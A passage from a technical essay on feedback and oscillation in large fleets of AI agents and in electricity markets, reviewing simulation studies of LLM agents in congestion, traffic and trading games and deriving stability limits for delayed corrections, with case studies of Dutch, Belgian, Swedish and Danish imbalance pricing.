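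Scarcity also decided the outcome in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where four agents drew on a shared energy reserve that refilled more slowly when it ran low. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve as long as their needs didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When their needs were 20% above that rate, all three groups ran it down, although a plan that served them better over time was available. The agents had instructions to protect their own supply and couldn't communicate. Like most of the overloads in the capacity games, this was steady overuse rather than oscillation.

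### Drivers who watch only the car ahead

Traffic can oscillate without any shared broadcast. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove around a 230-metre circular track at a steady speed, and stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulated the same track with 22 cars driven by the language model GLM-4-Flash. Twice a second, the model received each car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap was closing, and output a change of speed. A conventional program prevented collisions.

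Stop-and-go waves formed here too. The average speed fell to 5.4 metres per second, compared with 7.8 for cars that followed a standard formula. Individual speeds varied by about 2 metres per second around the average, while those of the formula-driven cars hardly varied. With 22 cars on the track, five language-model drivers caused congestion in 6 of 11 runs, and six drivers caused it in all 10 runs. With ten cars, traffic flowed freely even when language models drove them all.

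The cause seems to be almost the opposite of the one in the two-road game, where the agents agreed too much. Here, drivers in nearly the same situation sometimes made opposite choices. In one example, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two slowed slightly, but the one with the smallest gap sped up. These inconsistencies used up the space between cars until a driver had to brake hard, and the braking passed backwards from car to car.

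Qi and Guan tested whether random noise, a delay, or differences between cars could produce the same waves in formula-driven traffic, and none came close. But their language-model cars also used different software to turn decisions into acceleration, and none of the six controls ran a simple rule through that software, so the waves may come partly from the software. Each driver on this track also responds to only one neighbour, so the experiment shows how a disturbance travels from car to car, not how a fleet reacts to a common signal.

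### Traders with good and bad information

A shared signal can also help a fleet do its job. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were language models, which saw the price, its recent history and an imperfect estimate of the true value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the random traders.

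The models that traded most strongly on a given gap between price and value left the smallest error. In control terms, a higher gain improved the result, so this market was presumably still some way below the gain at which swings grow. However, Ross and colleagues mention that the language models amplified peak instability while reducing the average error.

The outcome was probably better than in the road game for two reasons. The traders had an estimate of where the price should end up, whereas the drivers had to guess one another's moves. The traders could also choose how much to buy or sell, so a small error could produce a small correction, while each driver could only pick one road or another.

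The benefit disappeared when the shared information was wrong. In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42 to 68% did when the comments were false, depending on the model.

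A larger fleet doesn't average out mistakes of this kind. If the errors of $N$ agents each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as the fleet grows. In a separate test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models made more similar choices, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Buying agents from several suppliers may therefore add less variety than an operator would hope.

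The simulated market had one asset and a true value that the traders couldn't influence. Real markets have neither simplification.

### Following the crowd

The drivers in the two-road game did worse when they chose the same road. If an option has no capacity limit, agents that copy one another don't face this penalty, and an early lead can keep growing. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received. For each way of showing the counts, the researchers ran eight separate groups, all with counts starting at zero, to check whether the same songs won every time.

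Visible counts pulled every model's recommendations away from those it made independently, and early choices usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. The researchers compared this with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. When the list was in random order, the models' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent ones as people's did. When the most popular songs came first, they moved four times as far. Later choices moved back towards independent taste in 15 of the 16 human groups, but not reliably in the groups of agents. Models that reasoned before answering were less prone to herding, but not consistently better at correcting it.

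The size of the gap is uncertain because the people had listened to different songs and the models had only read lyrics. When a fleet shares a limited resource, an agent may mistake a count of users for a recommendation. If it takes "most used" to mean "best", it will join the crowded server, which is again a response with the wrong sign.

### Which grid failures AI agents have reproduced

GPT agents choosing between two roads oscillated, overshooting repeatedly both when they had no report and when they saw yesterday's travel times. On the ring road, a second kind of oscillation spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

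The evidence for synchronised steps is weaker because the two-road game required all 50 drivers to choose at the same moment once a day. The game can't show whether agents that check a congestion report at different times would spread themselves out or drift into step, as the simulated refrigerators did.

A test of the software around AI models produced something close to a rebound. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and made the main AI provider fail, which moved the requests to a backup provider with a strict limit. An ordinary program retried the rejected requests all together after a fixed interval, and the backup rejected them again. This cycle sustained itself until the whole system failed. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which builds software that routes requests between AI providers. Because the program scheduled the retries, the result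 doesn't show when an AI agent would choose to try again.

No experiment here reproduced a mass disconnection in which agents decide to abandon a service after a brief fault. The nearest case is an accident described in *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, eleven coding agents shared one account with an AI provider, and three stopped for good after connection errors, although the provider could have served all eleven in turn. The three stopped because they couldn't recover, not because they chose to leave. The paper's larger tests used simple stand-ins for the agents.

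In the lasting jam after a warning, the drained reserve and the mispriced asset, the agents held the system steadily in a bad state. An alarm that looks for growing swings would miss this, so an operator would also have to compare the average cost with a benchmark such as random choice.

The eleven coding agents were doing real work when they failed, but all the other results come from laboratory tests. The two-road groups had at most 50 agents, and each group used a single model and nearly identical prompts. Agents in commercial use have different owners, instructions, tools and memories, which might supply the variety that kept the human groups balanced. But they may also have more in common than their owners realise if many of them run the same few models and read the same status page.

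The road game gives a rough gain for one model under one prompt. It also fixed the delay at one day and offered only two choices, so it can't show how the swings would change if the report arrived later or if agents could move part of their work.

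## Calculating how strong a response the loop can bear

Before any agent starts work, an operator who knows roughly how strongly and how late a fleet responds can calculate whether its swings will grow. The shower equation gives the point at which swings start to grow when someone adjusts a tap continuously. But AI agents usually act in rounds, in which they read a report, act on it and wait for the next one. This makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand.

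### A loop that works in rounds

Take a group of servers that a cloud provider wants to keep at a target number of jobs, and call the number of jobs above the target the gap. A negative gap means that the servers have too few. Jobs stay where they are until an agent moves them, so the gap carries over from one round to the next. In each round, the fleet moves a fixed fraction $k$ of the gap it sees, but the report it reads may be $d$ rounds old:

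$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

Here $x_t$ is the gap in round $t$, and $k$ is the gain of the whole fleet. If $d$ is zero, the agents act on the current round's gap and the result appears in the next round.

Without a delay, a gain of $k$ multiplies the gap by $1-k$ each round. A gain of 0.5 halves the gap, and a gain of 1 removes it in one round. Between 1 and 2, the fleet overshoots every time, but each gap is smaller than the last. Above 2, the gaps grow, so the upper limit is 2.

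A single round of delay halves that ceiling. Suppose the gap has been 100 jobs for two rounds and $k$ is 1, so the fleet removes the whole gap shown in the previous round's report. The fleet keeps correcting a gap it has already removed, so the gap runs 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and repeats this six-round pattern without growing or fading.

To find the ceiling for any delay, look for the gain at which a swing keeps exactly the same size. Such a swing is a regular wave, $x_t = \cos(\theta t)$, where $\theta$ is the angle it covers in one round. From one round to the next, the wave changes by

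$$x_{t+1} - x_t = -2\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\sin\!\left(\theta\left(t+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The fleet's correction is $-k\cos(\theta(t-d))$, and it has to equal this change in every round. For the sizes to match, $k$ must be $2\sin(\theta/2)$. For the timing to match, $\theta(d+\tfrac12)$ must be $\pi/2$, which means that the delay plus half a round takes up a quarter of the swing. Together, these give

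$$k_{\max} = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$$

and a swing that lasts $4d+2$ rounds. Some faster swings also satisfy the timing condition, but only at higher gains.

Itkin (2026) proves in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the gap dies out at every positive gain below this ceiling and that the loop is unstable at every gain above it. A gain of zero leaves the gap unchanged, and a negative gain widens it.

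| Delay $d$ (rounds) | Ceiling on the fleet's gain | Length of the swing at the ceiling (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

For long delays, the ceiling is close to 1.57 divided by $d+\tfrac12$, which is nearly the same as the limit for the shower. The formula adds half a round because the agents act only once per round.

### How adding agents uses up the margin

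If 1,000 agents each close only 0.1% of the gap per round, their combined gain is 1. With no delay, they would close the gap in one round. With a delay of two rounds, a gain of 1 is well above the ceiling of 0.618. A fleet that has been 100 jobs above its target for three rounds would swing to 200 below, then 400 above, then 700 below.

An operator who wants a twofold margin would set the gain to half the ceiling, 0.309. Each agent could then close about 0.031% of the gap per round. From the same start, the fleet overshoots to 28 jobs below the target, then 7 above, and the swings soon disappear. The gain has to be at most 4/27, or about 0.148, to avoid overshooting altogether.

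If the fleet grows to 2,000 agents with the same setting, the gain doubles to 0.618 and the swings no longer fade. At 3,000 agents, the swings grow over time. Each agent would still behave exactly as before if someone tested it alone.

The stability limit applies to the total gain of all the agents, regardless of who owns them. If two companies each run 400 agents that each close 0.1% of the gap, each fleet has a gain of 0.4 and would be stable alone at a delay of two rounds. Together they have a gain of 0.8 and are unstable. Neither company could find this out by testing its own fleet, so somebody has to know the total and divide the permitted gain among all the agents.

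### Gain margin, delay margin and the Nyquist test

Engineers measure the distance from the ceiling in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could grow before the swings stopped fading, and the delay margin is how much more delay the loop could have before the same thing happened. With a gain of 0.309 and a delay of two rounds, the gain margin is 2. The ceiling falls to 0.347 at a delay of four rounds and 0.285 at five, so the delay margin is two rounds.

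An operator can't rely on both margins in full at once, because each assumes that the other quantity stays constant. If the delay grows from two rounds to three, the ceiling falls to 0.445 and the gain margin shrinks from 2 to 1.44. Growing the fleet by half would then make it unstable, although the same growth would have been safe at the two-round delay.

Few real fleets follow an equation as simple as this one. The engineer Harry Nyquist published a more general test in 1932, which works from measured responses. Imagine cutting the loop at the point where the agents read the signal. Feed them a small, regular wave, let them act on it, and record the wave that comes back in the real signal. It will usually return with a different size and timing. At some frequency $f^*$, though, it lines up exactly with the wave that went in, so that it could take that wave's place if someone reconnected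 the loop. If $L(f^*)$ is the size of the returning wave divided by the size of the original, then

$$\text{gain margin} = \frac{1}{L(f^*)}$$

A swing fades if the returning wave is smaller than the original and grows if it is larger. In the example with a delay of two rounds, the waves line up when a swing lasts ten rounds. At a gain of 1, the wave comes back 1.62 times as large as the original. At a gain of 0.309, it comes back half as large, which again gives a margin of 2.

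This short version is enough when the waves line up at only one frequency, or when the response is weaker at all the others. The full test is to plot the returning wave's size and timing at every frequency as a curve, then count how many times the curve winds around a critical point.

This method suits AI agents because it doesn't require knowing how they decide. A provider could add a small wave to the congestion report for part of the fleet, measure how many jobs move in response, and scale the result up to the whole fleet. The estimate is valid only if doubling the wave roughly doubles the number of jobs moved, and if the agents still respond the same way a week later.

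### When only bounds are known

Sometimes an operator knows a limit on how strongly the agents can respond but doesn't know their timing. The small-gain condition covers this case. Suppose the fleet's response is never more than $g_1$ times as large as the change in the signal, and the response never changes the signal by more than $g_2$ times its own size. The loop is stable if

$$g_1\,g_2 < 1$$

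because every disturbance then shrinks on each trip round the loop. The delay doesn't matter. The agents may differ from one another and change their behaviour over time, as long as they stay within the bound, which makes the condition appealing for controllers as hard to predict as language models.

It doesn't work for the servers described so far, though. A gap there never fades by itself, so a small but constant mistake by the agents would build up without limit, and no finite $g_2$ exists. The condition becomes useful if, for example, one-tenth of the gap disappears in each round without any action by the agents:

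$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

A constant push can now build up to at most ten times its own size, so any gain below 0.1 is safe at every delay. If the operator knows that the delay is two rounds, Itkin's exact formula for this kind of loop gives a limit of 0.647. An operator who doesn't know the delay is therefore limited to less than one-sixth of that gain.

### Consumers who respond to the wholesale price

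Economists have long argued for passing wholesale electricity prices on to consumers as they change, so that people use less when power is scarce. This connects consumers and power stations in a feedback loop. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, derived a condition for this loop to be stable.

In the simplest version of their model, the grid operator forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of the last unit the power stations must produce to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust their demand to that price, and the new demand becomes the next forecast. The operator knows the producers' costs but has no information about how consumers will react.

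Whether the price settles depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity demanded or supplied changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose consumers have an elasticity of 0.4 and producers 0.5, and the price starts 10% too high. Demand falls to 4% below normal. To make producers supply 4% less, the operator lowers the price to 8% below normal. Demand then rises to 3.2% above normal, and the next price is 6.4% too high. Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the last. If the consumers' elasticity were 0.6, each swing would be 1.2 times the size of the last, and the price would never settle.

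Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the ratio of consumers' to producers' elasticity stays below 1 at every price. This condition has the same form as the small-gain condition and, like it, isn't met by every stable system. In one of their examples, the ratio reached 2 but the market was still stable, because some of the demand didn't depend on the price. They proved this with a modified definition of elasticity, which kept the ratio below 1.

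A stable market can still be a turbulent one. When demand also varies for reasons unrelated to price, their upper limit on the average fluctuation is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the highest elasticity ratio. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this limit five times as high. The actual fluctuations may be smaller, but an operator has a reason to keep some margin even if the loop never becomes unstable.

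Letting the operator forecast from several past intervals of demand had limited benefit. In the researchers' simulations, no such forecast could stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, though some could still calm small disturbances at ratios up to about 3.

They also found that a small group of consumers on real-time prices is unlikely to destabilise the grid, because everyone else's demand stays fixed and dilutes the response. The risk comes when a large share of consumers joins. A successful trial with a few thousand households is therefore weak evidence that a national scheme would be stable, for the same reason that 1,000 agents can be stable and 3,000 unstable.

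The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on each station's output. It also assumes that consumers decide how much power to use based only on the current price, whereas someone who postpones the laundry still has to do it later.

Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, added that memory. Their consumers can put off using electricity but find a growing backlog increasingly inconvenient. They end up responding to the change in price since the last interval. If producing a quantity $x$ costs $\alpha x^2$ and a backlog of $x$ causes inconvenience worth $\beta x^2$, prices settle if and only if

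$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < \frac{1}{2}$$

In the simulations, prices settled at a ratio of 0.48 and swung ever more widely at 0.51. Consumers who hardly mind waiting have a low $\beta$, so they shift a lot of demand for a small saving, which amounts to a high gain. The limit is one half because, when the price alternates between too high and too low, it changes by twice its deviation from one interval to the next. Consumers who respond to the change therefore react twice as strongly as they would to the deviation.

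Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for consumers who depart from their planned consumption. At the ratio of 0.51, a small penalty was enough to make prices settle. The penalty makes consumers shift less demand, which lowers the gain without changing the price formula. The result assumes a single typical consumer and a single typical producer, and the exact limit depends on the chosen cost formulas.

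### A price tied to the grid's frequency

Decentral Smart Grid Control revives Berger and Schweppe's idea of calculating a price from the local frequency. The price rises as the frequency falls, and customers reduce their consumption in proportion. In *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control* (2015), Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues studied what happens when customers respond late.

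Adding up the motion of all the machines on the grid gives an equation very like the one for the shower:

$$\frac{d\omega(t)}{dt} = -\alpha\,\omega(t) - \gamma\,\omega(t-\tau)$$

Here $\omega$ is the deviation in frequency, $\alpha$ is the damping that the machines provide without any delay, $\gamma$ is the strength of the customers' response to the price, and $\tau$ is their delay. The flows of power between machines cancel out in the sum, so the result applies to a network of any shape. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$, the grid becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

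$$\tau_c = \frac{\arccos(-\alpha/\gamma)}{\sqrt{\gamma^2-\alpha^2}}$$

With the study's values, a damping of 0.1 per second and a response of 0.25 per second, the critical delay is about 8.7 seconds. Without damping, the formula reduces to the shower's limit, where gain times delay equals 1.57. If the customers' response is weaker than the damping, this instability can't occur at any delay, much as the self-correcting servers stay stable at any delay when the fleet's gain is below 0.1.

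Much shorter delays can also be dangerous, because machines in different places can swing against each other, as Iberia and eastern Europe did. The sum does not show these swings. Schäfer and colleagues modelled a small grid with one power station and three consumers, where each swing takes about two seconds. A response that arrives one second late, or half a swing, pushes the machines in the direction they are already moving, so the swing grows. A response that arrives a full swing late opposes the motion again. In the servers' loop a longer delay is always worse, but in this grid stable and unstable ranges alternate as the delay increases. An operator who tests a real system at only one or two delays could therefore miss an unstable range.

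The study's remedy is for customers to respond to the average frequency over the last two seconds. A swing that lasts about two seconds nearly cancels out in the average, so customers respond only to slower changes. With this averaging, no short delay made the four-machine grid unstable.

Averaging adds delay, because a two-second average describes the frequency as it was about a second ago. This lowered the critical delay from 8.7 seconds to about 8, and longer averaging would lower it further. Beyond the critical delay, no amount of averaging stabilises the grid. *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (2019) similarly notes that averaging over past states cannot guarantee stability in the grid's second layer of control.

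These formulas describe small disturbances. To see what larger ones do, the researchers simulated the four-machine grid for 1,500 seconds from each of 1,000 random starting states at each delay. With averaging and a delay of about four seconds, the grid recovered almost every time, and more often than with no delay. They couldn't explain why. They needed such long simulations because some disturbances seemed to die away and then grew again, which suggests that a short trial could make an unstable system look stable.

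These results all come from models with at most a few dozen machines, in which every customer has the same delay and averages over the same period. The study describes delays of up to five seconds as realistic for future grids. An AI agent that reasons before it acts could easily take longer, though it would probably also control something that changes more slowly than grid frequency.

### Delayed correction among language models

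Itkin applied the same mathematics to language-model agents that discuss a question while another agent checks their claims. By the time the checker has read a claim, looked up evidence and replied, the others may have revised or repeated it, so the correction addresses an error from several rounds ago. If the checker is too forceful or too slow, the agents could swing from one error to the opposite one.

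In the model, each agent's error is a number that can be positive or negative. The agents move towards one another's views, and the checker pulls them towards the truth. When both influences arrive with the same delay, their gains add up, and the total has the same ceiling as for the servers, which is 0.618 at a delay of two rounds. A weaker correction is less likely to cause oscillation. But if some agents persistently spread a false claim, the group settles on a partly wrong answer, and a weaker correction may leave a larger error.

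The experiments gave mixed results. In the first kind of experiment, agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. Ordinary software suggested a correction equal to half of each agent's error, calculated from either the latest estimate or one from five rounds earlier. The agents had instructions to follow both this suggestion and their peers. This gain of 0.5 is below the ceiling of 2 for no delay but above the ceiling of 0.285 for a five-round delay, so the errors should die out without the delay and oscillate with it.

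They largely did. Errors varied more at the longer delay in five of the six models tested. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was nearly five times as large. Depending on the model, 58 to 100% of runs with the longer delay overshot the right answer in both directions, compared with 0 to 4% of runs without it.

Several things weaken this evidence. The runs had only 22 rounds, too few to show whether the swings would have lasted. The comparison that gave five out of six wasn't the one in the original analysis plan, which excluded runs with little movement. A mistake in the original program also recorded every delay as one round too long. Above all, software calculated the gain, and the agents only had to pass it on. The experiment therefore shows that language models can carry an oscillation built into their instructions, but not that they would produce one themselves.

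A second experiment came closer to ordinary use. Three agents answered 400 factual questions over 48 rounds alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the model checked the agents' answers, either immediately or five rounds late. This took 226,800 requests to the model, but Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made errors vary more or less. The agents often declined to answer, and a missing answer is neither right nor wrong. On one of the two sets of questions, they declined slightly less often when the checker was late.

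The equation also depends on how far a written correction moves an agent, which this experiment didn't measure. An agent may accept a correction completely, ignore it or stop answering, and a fixed fraction of the error describes none of these well. Itkin also points out that the exact ceilings may not hold if agents receive corrections of different strengths or if the delay varies at random.

### Responses that are all or nothing

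Every ceiling so far assumes that a small gap produces a small response, but many agents can't scale their response to the gap. An agent with one job either moves it or leaves it, and a driver takes one road or the other.

Suppose the agents together move 100 jobs whenever the report shows any gap. The gain is then 1 for a gap of 100 jobs, 10 for a gap of 10, and 100 for a gap of one. It rises as the fleet approaches balance, eventually exceeding every ceiling in the table. As the gap grows, the gain falls until the swing stops growing.

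The result is a swing that settles at a fixed size. With a delay of two rounds and a starting gap of 50, the fleet ends up cycling between 250 jobs above the target and 250 below, and one cycle takes ten rounds. In general, the distance from the top of the swing to the bottom is

$$(2d+1)\,M$$

where $M$ is the number of jobs that the fleet moves in a round. With no delay, the fleet swings across the target every round, which is what the drivers in the two-road game did when they switched in lockstep.

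For this kind of fleet, an operator has to ask how large a swing the servers can tolerate, not whether the gain is low enough. Halving the number of jobs that move in a round halves the swing, and cutting the delay from two rounds to one reduces it by two-fifths. *Decentral Load Control for Grid Stabilization* describes Lu and Hammerstrom's proposal for electrical devices that switch on and off according to the grid frequency, which adds a delay between switching events to prevent oscillation. That delay helps by keeping devices from switching back immediately, whereas the delay in the formula comes from acting on old information and makes the swing larger.

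A response that levels off at large gaps is much less of a problem. Itkin simulated a network in which corrections were proportional to small errors but could not exceed a maximum. At delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings began within about 2% of the gain the formula predicted, and the test was too coarse to detect a smaller difference. The maximum kept the swings from growing forever, but it didn't raise the gain at which they began.

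The ceiling can also apply to a fleet in which each agent either responds fully or not at all, provided that the number of agents that respond rises steadily with the gap. If 10 agents move their jobs at a gap of 100 and 20 do at a gap of 200, the fleet has a gain of 0.1. But if the agents all run the same model and read the same report, they may well all move at the same gap.

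## Choosing what to publish, when and in what form

An operator usually can't set the gain of agents that belong to other companies, but it can choose the report they read. The report may give a price, a quantity or a forecast. It also has a publication delay, an interval between updates and a resolution, and the agents may just receive it or also tell the operator what they plan to do. If a report comes out every minute with a two-minute delay, it is two to three minutes old whenever an agent reads it, and all of that time adds to the delay in the feedback loop.

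### The Dutch invitation to help

Grid operators have tried several of these choices with the imbalance price. TenneT's *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022) describes an unusually open approach. Every minute, with a two-minute delay, TenneT publishes how much reserve power it has activated and at what prices, so that every company, not only its contracted providers, can help correct an imbalance. Helping without an instruction from the operator is called passive balancing.

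Sweden publishes its estimate of the imbalance price up to 30 minutes after delivery, too late for anyone to act on it. Swedish prices became far more volatile after a market reform in March 2025, their standard deviation rising from 54 to 147 euros. The research organisation Energiforsk then commissioned a review of whether Sweden should publish sooner, *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) see the main benefit of earlier publication as a response from small plants and batteries that can't meet the requirements for formal reserves. These are often cheaper than the reserves and can respond before the operator has to activate any.

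Their best evidence comes from Belgium. In 2012, its grid operator, Elia, began paying companies the full imbalance price for deviations that helped the grid. Greenhouse owners with small gas-fired plants started watching Elia's live data and adjusting their output, which provided up to 200 megawatts of unplanned support. Belgium has added 14,000 megawatts of renewable capacity since 2009, but its imbalances are back at their 2009 level.

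Passive balancing may be only part of the explanation. Germany halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, and its rules formally forbid passive balancing. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mostly attribute the reduction to better forecasts, cooperation between the four German grid operators, and a market that lets companies trade until five minutes before delivery. But German companies seem to balance passively despite the rules.

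The main risk is overreaction. Frequent updates favour automated traders and can add to overshoots. Battery operators can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price is almost certain, and then all deliver at full power. Elia is considering limits on how quickly batteries may change their output, and it plans to publish price forecasts to prevent oscillations. A forecast gives companies more time to act, but if it doesn't account for their reaction, too many of them may respond to the same shortage.

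### Belgian batteries that react to one price

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if more batteries in Belgium reacted to the imbalance price. The simulator works through 2023 minute by minute. It adds the batteries' output to Belgium's actual imbalance, then covers the total with the cheapest reserves that companies had offered at the time. It calculates a price from the reserves used so far in the quarter-hour, and the batteries receive that price two minutes later. Each battery discharges at full power above one price, charges at full power below another, and otherwise does nothing. Its output changes the next imbalance, which in turn affects the price.

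The operator's balancing costs fell most, by about 12.5%, with 200 megawatts of added batteries. Costs rose as more batteries joined, and at 450 megawatts and above they were higher than with no added batteries. The study reports participation in megawatts, not as a share of the market. For scale, the researchers class any imbalance above 150 megawatts as extreme.

In a simplified example of the overshoot, the grid is 100 megawatts short, and 300 megawatts of batteries all discharge in response to the high price. This leaves a surplus of 200 megawatts. The price drops, the batteries all start charging, and the grid is 400 megawatts short. If the batteries spend equal time in each state, the average shortage is still 100 megawatts, the same as if they had done nothing.

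In the simulation, too, the imbalances changed markedly from minute to minute as capacity grew, while the quarter-hour averages stayed almost the same. Companies pay or earn according to their average imbalance over the quarter-hour, so their bills don't reflect the swings. The operator still has to buy reserves to cover the swings and doesn't recover the full cost.

This helps explain why reacting stayed profitable. Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first batteries joined and more slowly after about 200 megawatts, but it was still positive at 450 megawatts and above. An owner who stopped reacting would give up that profit and barely reduce the overshoot. Once there were at least 100 megawatts of batteries, cautious owners, who waited for more extreme prices, earned more than owners who took a medium risk. Their stricter thresholds may have kept them out of some overshoots.

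Bruninx and colleagues compared three price formulas. The current one has a deadband, which keeps the price neutral when the imbalance is below 25 megawatts. Above that, the price can jump to that of the most expensive reserve in use. The second formula smooths this jump. The third averages the prices of automatic and manual reserves, weighted by how much of each the operator used. If 95 megawatts of automatic reserve cost 100 euros per megawatt-hour and 5 megawatts of manual reserve cost 400, the first two formulas give a price of 400 and the third gives 115.

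The weighted average was the most robust formula and gave the lowest costs from 300 megawatts upwards, probably because its milder prices set off fewer batteries. With less capacity, when the grid could still use more help, the other two formulas did better. Under all three, costs fell and then rose as battery capacity grew, so changing the formula didn't remove the problem. The researchers suggest that the operator could instead require batteries to respond in a prescribed shape, or penalise those that contribute to large overshoots.

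The exact thresholds are uncertain. The 2023 imbalances already include the reactions of real Belgian companies, so the simulated batteries add to an unknown amount of existing reaction. The simulator also leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries. It models batteries that don't adjust for their own effect on the price, whereas real traders may learn to do so.

### When the imbalance reverses

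A signal can also mislead companies if it covers a longer period than the problem lasts. Suppose the Dutch grid is 60 megawatts short for ten minutes and then has 60 megawatts too much for five. Over the quarter-hour, it is 20 megawatts short on average. A single price for everyone, based on that average, would still reward companies for adding power in the last five minutes, when the grid already had too much.

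TenneT's *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing* (2021), an application to the Dutch regulator, describes a second danger. When the total for the quarter-hour is close to zero, companies with a surplus gain if it ends on one side of zero, and those with a shortage gain if it ends on the other. Each group may adjust its output to push the total towards the side that benefits it, and together they can make the grid oscillate.

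TenneT therefore uses two prices in quarter-hours when it has needed reserves in both directions, unless the net amount in use only rose or only fell. A company that is short pays the price of extra power, and one with a surplus receives the price of reducing power, which may be negative. Suppose these prices are 300 and −100 euros per megawatt-hour. A company that delivered 10 megawatt-hours more than planned would earn 3,000 euros if the single price were 300. With two prices, it would pay 1,000 euros. The company would lose money on either a surplus or a shortage, so its safest course is to return to its plan.

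Dual pricing also punishes companies that helped before the imbalance reversed. If they fear a reversal, they may not help at all, so TenneT tries to keep dual pricing below 10% of quarter-hours. Market parties asked for faster data so that they could stop helping in time. In 2021, the data was delayed by three minutes, and TenneT hesitated to remove the delay entirely because that might make the system easier to game. By March 2022, the delay was two minutes.

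TenneT based its case on reasoning about incentives, not on a trial. Most of the seven parties that answered its consultation agreed, but one called the dangers of single pricing somewhat speculative. Another pointed out that the Netherlands had larger swings between quarter-hours than Germany or Belgium, despite its dual pricing. TenneT replied that the countries' systems differ in too many other ways to compare.

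A national price also does not reflect local limits. In late 2023 and early 2024, Dutch grid operators recorded unexpected flows above the rated capacity at several substations. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, suggest that one likely cause among several was companies reacting together to the imbalance price. They propose that local grid operators forecast congestion half an hour ahead and warn the companies in that area. Those companies would no longer earn the full reward for a deviation that helped the national balance but worsened the congestion. In a simulation of part of the Dutch grid, this reduced the peaks and kept the incentive elsewhere. A cloud provider that publishes one load figure for a whole region could have the same problem if a few of its servers are already full.

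### Five-minute prices on Bornholm

In a test in 2014 and 2015, the EcoGrid EU project sent a new electricity price every five minutes to about 1,900 homes on the Danish island of Bornholm, where automatic controllers adjusted heat pumps and other devices. The households didn't tell the project how they would respond, so it had to predict this. *Demand response in a market environment* (Larsen, 2016) describes the prediction model, which estimated consumption from past and current prices, the weather and the usual daily pattern.

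Larsen's model estimated the homes' largest response at 680 kilowatts, or 21.6% of peak demand, with nearly all of it arriving within ten minutes. Consumption rose every time the market signal was for the largest increase, and fell 80% of the time when the signal was for the largest decrease.

The size of the response was harder to predict. The model's estimates of total consumption were off by 5.4% on average, which at peak demand is about 170 kilowatts, or a quarter of the largest response. The response also depended on the direction of the price change. Consumption kept rising as the price fell further below normal, but a price slightly above normal reduced consumption almost as much as a much higher one would. Many devices could be switched on remotely but not off. A single figure for the fleet's gain would therefore have been wrong for price increases, price cuts or both.

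Some of the load had nothing to do with the price. The model's errors spiked at six every Monday morning, and a manufacturer explained that its devices all cleaned their hot-water tanks at that time. Larsen warns that if only a few manufacturers supply the devices, one faulty software update could remove much of the response without warning. Adding indoor temperatures improved the forecast a little, even though few thermometers worked reliably and some residents put theirs in the fridge to make the heating come on.

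A second test sent separate prices to 28 homes to keep their combined demand below a limit, but demand exceeded the limit every day for two months. When the homes' price was higher than everyone else's, they used less than the model predicted for the ordinary price only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Larsen suspects the 30-minute delay in the meter readings caused the failure, but 28 homes may also have been too few to predict.

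Larsen's simulations also produced oscillations, because a market that ignored the rebound in demand kept setting prices for a response that differed from the real one. If all of Denmark's heat pumps behaved this way, demand could change by 100 megawatts in one direction and then by 100 in the other 15 minutes later. Consumption in the trial was 66% more volatile than in the simulations, but this is weak evidence for the same oscillation, because unreliable meters and interruptions to the trial also added to the volatility.

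### Asking for plans before setting the price

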